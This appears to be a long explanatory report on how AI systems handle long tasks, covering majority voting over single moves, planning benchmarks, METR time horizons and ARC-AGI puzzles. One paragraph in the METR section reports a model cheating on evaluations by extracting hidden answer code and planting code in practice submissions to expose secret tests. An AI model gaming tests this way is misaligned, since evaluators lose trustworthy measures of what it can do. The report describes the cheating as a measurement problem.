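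The model makes only one move per request. Each request contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model replies with the next move and the new position, and a program copies both into the next request. Because each request starts afresh, the model never sees a long history or its own old mistakes. Its error rate per move stayed about the same regardless of the number of disks, unlike the rates that Sinha and colleagues measured over long conversations.

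At each step the program collects at least three answers and accepts one only when it is three votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability *p*, the program requires a lead of *k* votes, and there is only one wrong answer to compete with, then

*chance of choosing the right answer = p<sup>k</sup> ÷ (p<sup>k</sup> + (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>)*

For a model that is right 99.9% of the time, the required lead makes an enormous difference:

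| Lead required | Chance of a wrong choice at one step | Chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1 in 1,000 | practically zero |
| 2 votes | about 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 votes | about 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

The lead a task needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the compute required rises only slightly faster than the task's length.

The formula holds only if the model doesn't keep repeating its mistakes, so Meyerson and colleagues tested the model twice on the same 10,000 steps. It got none of them wrong both times. In the full run, though, a few steps were much harder than the rest for no obvious reason. One took 18 votes to settle. In the sample wrong answers to that step, the model read the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end.

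To make such repeated mistakes rarer, the program discards any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. About one in 1,000 short answers was wrong, compared with about one in ten answers of more than about 700 tokens. In one long answer, the model misread the position early on and then reasoned in circles until it ran out of space. Meyerson and colleagues found it better to discard badly formatted answers than to repair them with software, as some researchers do, because an answer in the wrong format often contains other mistakes.

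A person taking ten seconds per move would need about 2,900 hours, or nearly a year and a half of full-time work. Measured by human working time, this is among the longest tasks any AI system has completed without an error, but the system's model was good only at a task that takes a person seconds.

### Who divided the puzzle into moves

The model didn't have to work out how to solve the puzzle, because every request included the strategy. The strategy was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the last move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it where it is. Anyone who follows these two rules will finish the puzzle without looking ahead or understanding why they work.

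Meyerson and colleagues say they chose to study execution rather than insight, which is coming up with a plan. They also report that language models asked for a strategy most often suggest the one used in the experiment, so the model could probably have come up with the plan itself. But the Tower of Hanoi is a textbook puzzle with a famous solution, unlike most six-week projects.

The puzzle suits their method in two other ways. Three short lists describe the position completely, so a fresh request can include all the information needed to choose the next move. Each position also has only one correct next move under the strategy, so a program can count identical answers as votes. A half-built website is much harder to describe in a paragraph, and it has no single correct next line of code.

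In a preliminary experiment, Meyerson and colleagues had the model divide multiplication problems itself. In separate requests, the model split a multiplication into two simpler problems and said how to combine the results, voted on the proposed splits, and solved the smallest pieces. With enough votes, the system solved all the problems with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. The system did find its own steps in this small case, but the model had probably seen the method many times, since children learn it at school. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether there are important problems that nobody can divide this way, or for which finding the division would take too much computation.

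### Puzzles in which the system must find the steps

Computer scientists have for decades studied automated planning, the search for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting position to a goal. A planning problem specifies the objects, the allowed actions, the starting position and the goal. In Blocksworld, for example, a hand rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. Moving a block to its final place too early can bury another block that has to move first, so the order of moves matters.

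PlanBench, a collection of such problems from 2023, became the usual evidence that language models could not plan. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) describes one standard Blocksworld set as having 600 problems with three to five blocks. A disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, replaces the names of the actions and relations with misleading words. The logic is unchanged, so a program that searches through possible moves does equally well on both versions. A model that relies on having read about blocks will do worse on the disguised version, and early language models mostly failed it.

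PlanBench is no longer hard for the best models. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports results on four PlanBench problem sets, two of them disguised. Google's Gemini 3 Flash solved 97% of the problems on average with no help. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did not do as well on its own. It did much better inside a system built around PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, where it solved all the problems in three of the sets.

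Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set a much harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. Their Blocksworld problems have up to 477 blocks, and some solutions exceed 1,000 moves, compared with at most 16 moves in PlanBench's Blocksworld problems. They generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains, including moving lift passengers, delivering packages and pushing boxes around a grid. Each model had one attempt at each problem and no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. A later revision of the paper added models from 2026. For comparison, they ran Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planning program that had won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition.

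| System | Problems solved, ordinary names (of 360) | Problems solved, random names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

A general language model therefore found more plans than a program built only for planning, though it used far more computing power. Its performance also fell only slightly when random strings replaced all the names. In four of the domains, Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning showed that it had recognised the familiar puzzle behind the random names, so memory may have helped it there. In the other four, it never recognised the puzzle but still solved 134 problems, compared with 141 under the ordinary names.

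Some of these long plans need less foresight than their length suggests. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the goal from scratch, so it did not have to work out which block to move first. Corrêa and colleagues accepted any plan that worked, so the extra moves did not count against it. The model was weaker in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle where one wrong push can trap a box permanently. It solved 15 of 45 Sokoban problems, while the planner Scorpion Maidu solved 22. It fell further behind the planner at coordinating planetary rovers, where it solved 16 problems and the planner solved 31.

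These results are strong evidence against the view that language models can only carry out plans that people give them. They don't show that skill at short tasks made the planning possible. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5 plans much better than GPT-4.1 because its training targeted problems that require reasoning, and that training may have included many long problems.

### People working in ten-minute shifts

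If long tasks are chains of short ones, a group of people should be able to finish a long task even if each person works on it for only a few minutes. The research organisation Ought tested this in the autumn of 2018. Volunteers worked on programming problems that required some mathematical insight and would have taken one person 20 to 90 minutes. Each volunteer worked for ten minutes, then passed the code and a page of notes to someone who had never seen the problem.

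The 103 volunteers started 40 problems, spent 48 hours on them in total and solved four. Only 25 of the problems had more than five people working on them, so many never received enough time. Forty-one people worked in turn on the longest problem for almost seven hours. They made good progress, but one faulty line of code remained at the end because nobody could both understand the program and find the fault in ten minutes.

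One volunteer remembered opening ten pages of notes with no clear next step, and sometimes needing a whole turn to read them. Work went best when an earlier volunteer had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. Some volunteers spent their turns tidying the notes for those who came after, and others labelled each note so the next person could tell what to skip.

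All these volunteers were generally intelligent and could program. They struggled because they had to divide the problem and pass on what they understood of it. Meyerson and colleagues did that part of the work in advance for their model. But Ought did not run a careful comparison with people working alone, and the volunteers had little practice. Some of this would also be easier for a language model, which can read ten pages of notes in seconds.

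In a second experiment, Ought (2020) asked people to check work in pieces instead of producing it. An expert read a film review and made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, then supported the claim with smaller claims and short quotations. A second expert picked quotations that counted against the claim. Judges who had not read the review each saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely that step was to hold. The method accepted a claim only if every step seemed sound.

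There were 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. With the best settings, the method accepted 10 of the true claims and only one of the false ones. But Ought chose those settings after seeing the results, and other reasonable settings did much worse. Judges who saw a claim with no argument did no better than chance, so the pieces of the arguments did carry useful information. But different judges gave very different answers about the same step.

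The judges' most common mistake was failing to notice that the text lacked support for a claim. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread abroad despite a ban in China. The supporting claims said that the reviewer stressed the film's politics and was excited that it was spreading. Each was reasonable, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, and no single quotation could show the error. In another case, only remarks scattered across the review made it clear that some "rich kids" and "brats" were adults.

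### Noticing that a plan is wrong

Together, these experiments support the part of the composition claim that concerns carrying out known steps. If somebody can write down the steps, and a program can tell whether two answers agree, a modest model can follow the steps for as long as anyone will pay to run it. Accumulated errors are an engineering problem with a known and fairly cheap solution.

The evidence on finding the steps is good only for problems with complete, accurate rules and a fixed goal, because every planning test above used such problems. A tennis club's developer isn't given complete rules. They have to discover that members share accounts, or that the payment service rejects some cards, and may learn in the fifth week that the first week's plan was a mistake.

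A test of whether a system detects such mistakes has to include plans that can't work. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) describes a benchmark that makes small changes to solvable problems so that they have no solution, such as removing the only truck in the city where a package has to go. A good agent should report that the task is impossible instead of producing a confident plan with a hidden flaw. The benchmark also has solvable problems that need between 2 and 63 actions, but the number of actions is a poor guide to difficulty. Carrying balls between rooms takes many moves that all follow one pattern, while a short Blocksworld problem can require careful thought about which goal to achieve first.

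Defenders of the composition claim can reply that noticing a flaw is also a short task, since it only requires asking whether anything is missing. Ought's judges could ask that, but they often could not tell, because the information they needed was in a part of the review they had not seen. A model with the whole project in its input might spot the problem immediately, but it would succeed because it could see the whole project, which the composition claim says is unnecessary.

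## Benchmarks scored by how long people take

Sums and puzzles are useful for studying long chains of steps because researchers can count the steps. They can't do this for ordinary professional work, so METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced this method, and METR's chart of time horizons soon became one of the best-known pictures of AI progress. The New York Times compared the chart to Moore's law, the long-running doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

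### How METR measures a time horizon

The version of the test that METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person seconds and the longest about 30 hours. A typical task is to write a particular function or train a program that sorts data into categories. All are verifiable, meaning a program can check the result quickly. METR also makes them self-contained, so an outsider can do them without knowing a company's history.

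METR then pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. They get the same instructions as the AI agents. Usually about four people try each task, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data by two Berkeley statisticians. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the task's length is two hours, while the ordinary average is two hours and 20 minutes. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable times and relied mainly on experts' estimates.

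An agent normally gets six separate attempts at each task, with limits on how long it can work and how much it can write. METR ignores the time the agent takes. When an agent succeeds, it is usually several times faster than a person. Reviewers check suspicious attempts for cheating and rescore them if necessary.

The last step is to fit a curve to each agent's successes and failures:

*chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)<sup>β</sup>)*

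Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula for reading off other horizons, which for 80% is

*T<sub>80</sub> = h × 0.25<sup>1 ÷ β</sup>*

GPT-5's time horizons of 137 minutes at 50% success and about 25 minutes at 80% success give a β of about 0.8. With that β, the curve predicts that GPT-5 succeeds at 98% of one-minute tasks and 86% of 15-minute tasks. Each doubling of task length raises the odds of failure by about three quarters.

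On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon therefore doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on every task of that length. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time, so GPT-5's horizon doesn't mean it can replace two hours of an experienced employee's work.

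### Why a thousand short problems are not a long task

METR counts solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, even though one person would need 1,000 hours, because a manager could give the problems to 1,000 people and have all the answers an hour later. Searching ten million words for one fact is similar, since each searcher can take a different part of the text. METR wants tasks that are harder to split. Its example is debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes another fault that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

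This rule excludes the security guard's shift and the sorting of 10,000 photographs. It probably also excludes Cognizant's million-move Tower of Hanoi, which would take one person about 2,900 hours. Mathematicians can calculate where every disk will be after any number of moves, so 1,000 people could start at different points and finish the puzzle in about three hours.

The composition claim depends on whether agents can link short steps together without a human manager, and METR's long tasks test this. An agent has to decide what to do first, keep track of what it has tried and notice when an approach has failed. But METR makes one part of the job easier by setting the goal and the standard of success in advance.

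### From seconds to a working week

In 2019, GPT-2 had a time horizon of about two seconds, according to a review of METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. GPT-4 reached about four minutes, roughly the time a person takes to look up a fact online. Later models progressed much faster:

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
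| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 59 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week |

METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, which is growth of about 3.3-fold a year. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, calculated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that the doubling time had fallen from about 210 days historically to 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. After METR revised its estimates in January 2026, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* put recent growth at tenfold a year.

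The individual figures became less certain as they grew. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model released in November 2025, METR gave a best estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Much of the progress that year depended on a few tasks. A forum discussion, *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, points out that METR's set then had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, and that those above two hours were mostly about cybersecurity. A developer could have raised a model's horizon by training it on cybersecurity exercises, without making it better at long tasks in general.

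METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes the January revision, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The larger set was soon inadequate. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, by then at METR, gave a range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. Cotra reported that the model could solve 14 of 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. When a model solves most of the longest tasks, researchers can't determine from the data the task length at which its success rate would fall to one half. In May, METR added Mythos Preview to its results with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

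Cheating was a separate difficulty. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same basic setup. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it hid code in its practice submissions to reveal the secret tests. Finding a way around an eight-hour task takes some skill, but not the skill the task was meant to measure. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts.

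### The November 2026 update

METR replaced the overstretched test on November 20, 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that abilities relevant to AI research and development (R&D) are also becoming harder to measure. Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than any in the old set, and some are much more open-ended.

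Growth continued on tasks with checkable answers. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That is tenfold a year, the same pace the forum post calculated in January. Most of the human times in the new set of tasks are estimates, though, so the working week is a much rougher figure than GPT-5's 137 minutes.

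The open-ended tasks required judgement about research. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says that the staff considered none of the designs useful. Faisal likewise says that none was good enough for METR to use, but also quotes METR's rating of Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, every model had been "clearly below the bar".

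The two statements are compatible if the bar was a minimum standard and a design had to exceed it to be worth running. On that reading, the models improved considerably in a year but still produced no design that METR wanted to run. An experienced researcher's first idea for a test is often not worth running either, so the result would be more informative with a human score for comparison.

In the other task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR probably used the same collection of rated arguments as in its September evaluation of Opus 5.5, where it described the collection as a test of reasoning about concepts (METR, 2026). If human experts set the correct grades, a model could lose points by disagreeing with their tastes as well as by reasoning badly. The questions about strangers' feelings in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* had the same problem.

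Earlier evaluations had found similar weaknesses. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to its ability. On a more open-ended research task, the model chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. It sometimes misread subtle instructions in difficult tasks. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. In early November, METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step beyond Anthropic's Fable 5.1, but limited that judgement to verifiable tasks.

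The most common explanation for the gap is training. Reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt, but the value of a new research direction may not become clear for years. The evidence so far fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because METR has only a few tests of judgement. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, told MIT Technology Review that tasks requiring judgement are much harder to study and quantify.

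### Whether human time measures difficulty

METR's curve assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time people take. Going from a three-minute task to a 30-minute task should then be as big a step for an AI system as going from 30 minutes to five hours, because both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the straight line with a flexible curve, the same for every model, that converts human time into difficulty.

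Their difficulty curve is almost flat between two and 30 minutes, so a model that could do METR's two-minute tasks could usually do its 30-minute tasks about as well. Outside that range, difficulty rose roughly as METR had assumed, so it increased much more between 30 minutes and five hours than between three and 30 minutes.

To check that the new curve was better and not just more flexible, they divided the tasks into groups of related ones, fitted the curve to four fifths of the groups, and predicted the results on the rest. Their method was more accurate than a version of METR's on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement was for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, which date from around the time of GPT-4. For the strongest models, the old and new curves were nearly the same.

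The flat stretch starts at around a few minutes, close to where short-horizon tasks end. On METR's tasks, a model that was good at two-minute work was already fairly good at half-hour work, as the transfer claim would predict. But the flat stretch could also come from the particular tasks METR chose for that range. Two hundred tasks are too few to tell whether half an hour of other work, such as editing a contract or planning a trip, is also no harder for a machine than two minutes of it.

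The flat stretch doesn't contradict the overall trend, which Nguyen and Fithian say they don't challenge. They also calculated an ability score for each model that isn't measured in time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's horizons almost perfectly. METR's chart is therefore a good record of how much models are improving at this set of tasks, but the minutes and hours on its axis are less trustworthy.

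The human times also contain errors. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the LessWrong author ErnestScribbler (2026), recalculated the horizons to allow for them. METR's averages leave out people who tried a task and failed, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the typical time for every task were wrong by as much as one professional differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. GPT-5's horizon could then be anywhere from one hour to more than five.

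The doubling time, by contrast, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is expected, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same number doesn't change the ratios between them. An error that grew with task length would change the doubling time. If METR's best professionals tended to do the hardest tasks, METR would underestimate how long those tasks take, and the true growth would be faster than its estimate. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

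A more basic complaint is that the method almost guarantees an exponential trend. According to *How to game the METR plot*, METR fits a curve that turns each extra solved task into a percentage increase in the horizon, so a model that solves one more task than the last will seem to continue the trend. METR also tends to add models that it expects to set new records. These are good reasons not to read much into the smoothness of the line. But the choice of curve doesn't explain why Opus 4.6 solved 14 tasks that take people more than eight hours, when GPT-4 had trouble with tasks of a few minutes.

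Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (2026) that benchmarks can rank models but can't show how many times better one is than another, because a small gain in score may be a huge gain in usefulness or almost none. To avoid this problem, METR measures tasks by how long people take to do them. This partly succeeds, because eight hours of work, unlike a benchmark score of 62%, means something to an employer. But if difficulty barely changes between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, a fifteenfold increase in a model's time horizon can reflect almost no change in ability, as Lewis would predict.

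### Other fields and messier work

Software suits language models unusually well because they can learn from vast amounts of code and automatic tests can check their work quickly. METR has applied its method to other kinds of task and found that horizons also grew exponentially, but from very different levels. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. A model with a 40-hour horizon in software and a horizon a thousand times shorter in another field would succeed half the time at tasks in that field that take a person about two and a half minutes.

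In some fields, how long a task takes people is a poor guide to whether AI can do it. Nguyen and Fithian mention two examples where human time was only weakly related to AI success. METR found this for questions about videos, and Mertens and colleagues found it when they had workers evaluate AI on a broad range of tasks from real jobs. This fits the results on quick visual judgements, where models fail at things people see in a second. A time horizon in such a field would be almost meaningless, because a model that fails at many ten-second tasks may succeed at many ten-minute ones.

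Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than most work. Agents in the original study did worse on messier tasks. In a later study, agents succeeded much less often when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. Code can pass every test and still be unusable, for instance because nobody else can understand it or it breaks the project's conventions. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* also argues that the tasks differ systematically from real work and that the horizons are far shorter at 80% reliability.

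The tennis club's website would take a person about 240 hours. A model with a 40-hour horizon and a curve as steep as GPT-5's would have about a one-in-five chance of completing it. That figure applies to a project specified as precisely as METR's, with requirements that don't change partway through. The odds are likely to be worse if the club leaves the model alone, and better if it checks the work every few days.

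### How the forecasts did

In the 2023 post that introduced t-AGI, Ngo also predicted what neural networks would probably be able to do by the end of 2025. He thought they would design, write and distribute whole apps, though not the most complex ones, and beat any person at any computer task that a typical office worker can do in ten minutes. He expected the best people to still be better at following a plan robustly over several days.

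The last of these predictions was correct. At the end of 2025, the longest horizon METR had measured was under five hours, even for well-specified software tasks. The prediction about apps was right or nearly right. By early 2026, Cotra could cite agents that had written imperfect versions of a web browser and a compiler from very precise specifications.

The prediction about ten-minute tasks was too strong. METR's curve for GPT-5 implies that the model failed about one in ten software tasks of that length, and software was one of the areas where it did best. In late 2026, people still did much better than the best models on many questions about pictures that people could answer at a glance.

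Ngo also guessed that t would grow about tenfold every year and a half. At that rate, the horizon would have grown about 60-fold from GPT-4's four minutes by the time Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, and on METR's figures it grew 72-fold. Ngo's rate gives a horizon of about 19 hours by November 2026, roughly half of the working week that METR reports. The forecast was excellent for software, but Ngo was writing about most cognitive tasks, and nobody has measured performance on those well enough to say how fast it is improving.

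Kokotajlo expected growth to speed up. One projection in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that he and his colleagues published in April 2025, has each doubling take less time than the one before. In a discussion that tdo (2025) began in *tdko's Shortform*, a commenter pointed out that this accelerating curve reached an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025, while GPT-5's was 25 minutes. The commenter took this as strong evidence against the curve and doubted that any model would close the gap that year.

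None did. Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, and if its success rate fell with task length as steeply as GPT-5's, its 80% horizon was a little under an hour. On that estimate, the accelerating curve was more than four times too high. Kokotajlo was closer about the direction of change, since the doubling time fell from 210 days to 135 and then to about 110. A single jump to a faster pace around 2024 would explain these figures nearly as well as steady acceleration. The post on tenfold growth predicted that the pace would drop again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing budgets, but it had not dropped by November 2026.

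The AI Futures Project has since become more confident again, for a different reason. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, start from METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. They calculate that this puts AI's contribution to research five months ahead of their scenario, and they now expect AI systems to be able to replace all of a company's human researchers in 2027. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses companies' own records of the work they delegate to AI to reach the opposite conclusion about the scenario.

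Cotra made her forecast in January 2026, when Opus 4.5 held the record at about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She suspected that growth had sped up and chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 and a 20% chance of more than 40. Seven weeks later, after the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra wrote that the forecast already looked much too conservative. She no longer thought it plausible that agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks in December.

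If a working week means 40 hours, METR's November result is at the upper end of Cotra's original range, with a month of the year left. The comparison is loose because the new tasks aren't the ones her forecast covered. But she also expected slower progress than occurred in her 2020 report on the cost of training, and she acknowledges the pattern in the title of her March post. So far, forecasts that assumed a faster trend than the long-run one have been more accurate.

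### Longer tasks and general ability

The horizon on software tasks grew about 15-fold in the almost two years between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It grew another 12-fold in the single year to Opus 4.6, although Nguyen and Fithian found that the tasks in this second stretch became difficult much more quickly. If long software tasks needed some ability that language models lack, this growth should have stopped somewhere between a minute and a week, but it did not slow down. Anyone who thinks these systems cannot plan has to explain how they complete a week of connected work, or argue that a week of well-specified programming involves very little planning.

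The same growth is much weaker evidence that training on short tasks was enough, because developers also trained these models on long software tasks, and METR's results can't separate the effects of the two. Progress in fields where developers can't easily provide practice on long tasks would help to separate them, but the measurements are poorest in those fields.

A long horizon also differs from the t in t-AGI, because METR requires success only half the time, on tasks from a few technical fields. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a working week doesn't make it a one-week AGI. By Ngo's standard, it would also have to beat most experts at negotiating, teaching and designing experiments. When METR tried to test experiment design, it found the designs inadequate.

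The horizons in different fields have grown in similar ways, which suggests that something general is improving, perhaps the models' basic understanding of text and their ability to notice mistakes. But the horizons still differ greatly between fields, which is hard to explain if length is the main obstacle. Grading a philosophical argument probably takes a person minutes, yet models that can complete programming tasks that would take a person a week still grade arguments worse than people do. For an employer who wants to know whether a model can do a new kind of work, the length of the work may matter less than whether anyone can check the answer.

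## Tests of unfamiliar situations

A task's length is separate from its unfamiliarity. Typing ten years of a tennis club's paper membership forms into a database could take someone three weeks, but hardly anything new turns up after the first few dozen forms. A puzzle with an unexplained rule may take half a minute, nearly all of it spent working out something the solver has never seen. METR's time horizons measure length, and outsiders can't tell how much of the work in its tasks is also new to the models. A system that could do the typing but not the puzzle would be evidence against the transfer claim, however long its time horizon.

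Whether a task is unfamiliar also depends on the solver. A puzzle that no person has seen may resemble thousands that a developer generated to train a model. Developers rarely publish their training data, so researchers who want to test models on unfamiliar tasks invent new ones and keep them secret.

### Puzzles with an unstated rule

The best-known tests of this kind are the ARC-AGI series. Chollet published the first version in 2019 with the paper that defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, up to 30 squares on a side. One hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid. In a made-up example, the first grid contains several blue shapes and the second contains only the largest, now red. Solving it requires some idea of objects and size, but no schooling.

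Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising earlier puzzles should not help, and a handful of examples is too few for ordinary training. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle on average, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a paper from the organisation that Chollet and Mike Knoop founded to run the tests. These are therefore short-horizon tasks, and language models failed at them for years. Chollet, quoted by Willison (2024), said that GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power.

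OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles, but o3 also differed from GPT-4o by reasoning at length before it answered. In March 2026, models that answer immediately still did poorly on the first version, despite years of growth in their training data. Learning to predict text, which has the shortest feedback of any training, was evidently not enough to solve half-minute puzzles with new rules.

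The foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025 to test reasoning models on more complicated rules. A puzzle may combine several rules, apply them in sequence, or use a shape as a symbol whose meaning the solver must infer. The foundation tried the puzzles on more than 400 untrained people to make sure that people could solve them, and they took about five minutes on average. The second version is therefore longer as well as harder, so novelty alone can't explain a drop in scores from the first.

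Leading models at first solved only a few percent of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2. The best entry in the 2025 contest, which limits computing power, reached 24% at a cost of $0.20 per puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). By December 2025, ARC Prize had verified scores of 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, at $2.20 per puzzle, and 54% for a system built on Gemini 3 Pro, at $30 per puzzle. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% in November 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

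Small systems have improved almost as much. Contest entries run on modest hardware without internet access. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 contest with 91.25%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87% on the public leaderboard using four graphics cards for twelve hours.

### How practice can make a new puzzle familiar

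The ARC Prize Foundation doubts that all this progress reflects better reasoning about new problems. A developer can have a model invent puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the solutions with a program, and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of such puzzles, the model may have practised something very similar to a secret test puzzle. The foundation noticed a clue when it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received ARC puzzles as grids of numbers, and the instructions included neither the name of the test nor the colour that each number stands for. Its reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches ARC's colour code.

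The clue shows that Gemini had seen ARC material, but not that its score depended on it. A result from the 2026 contest also suggests that targeted practice can raise scores considerably. A network with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard, above the 24% that won the contest a year earlier. Few people would call such a small, specialised network generally intelligent.

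Practice with similar problems makes a high score weaker evidence of ability with unfamiliar things in general, the same weakness Chollet found in tests of skill. The scores still have some value, because a person who has done many crosswords still has to solve today's.

### Games that do not explain their rules

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, click on a square or undo a move. Nobody explains what the keys do, what the coloured shapes are, or what counts as winning. A model is told little more than that it is playing a game and should win.

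The player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. Pressing a key might move one block and not another, which suggests that the first block is the player's piece. Touching a certain shape might end the level, which reveals part of the goal. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* compares this to physics, because the player forms a hypothesis, acts on it and revises it after a surprising result. The first level teaches the basic idea, and later levels add new mechanics that the player must combine with earlier ones. In one maze-like game, the player at first only has to find a way through, then has to deal with guards, and later with moving patrols.

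The designers tried to make the games unlike existing video games and unlike one another. They also left out words, numbers and symbols such as keys or flowers, which would favor players who knew what they meant. Of the 135 games, 110 are private and deliberately differ from the 25 that anyone can play, so practice on the public games should help less than it did with the older puzzles.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs:

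*score for a level = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²*

A model that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25% for that level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and the foundation caps the credit for using fewer actions than the baseline. The formula rewards fast learning because it counts the actions a model takes to find out the rules, but it does not penalize time spent thinking.

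ARC Prize often says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished every level. For many games, six or more did. Most games take a few minutes, and none should take much more than 20. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, so it excludes those who got stuck. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders estimate from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in a low human score, but the scoring formula leads to a similar figure. A person who finished every level with 44% more actions than the baseline would score 48%.

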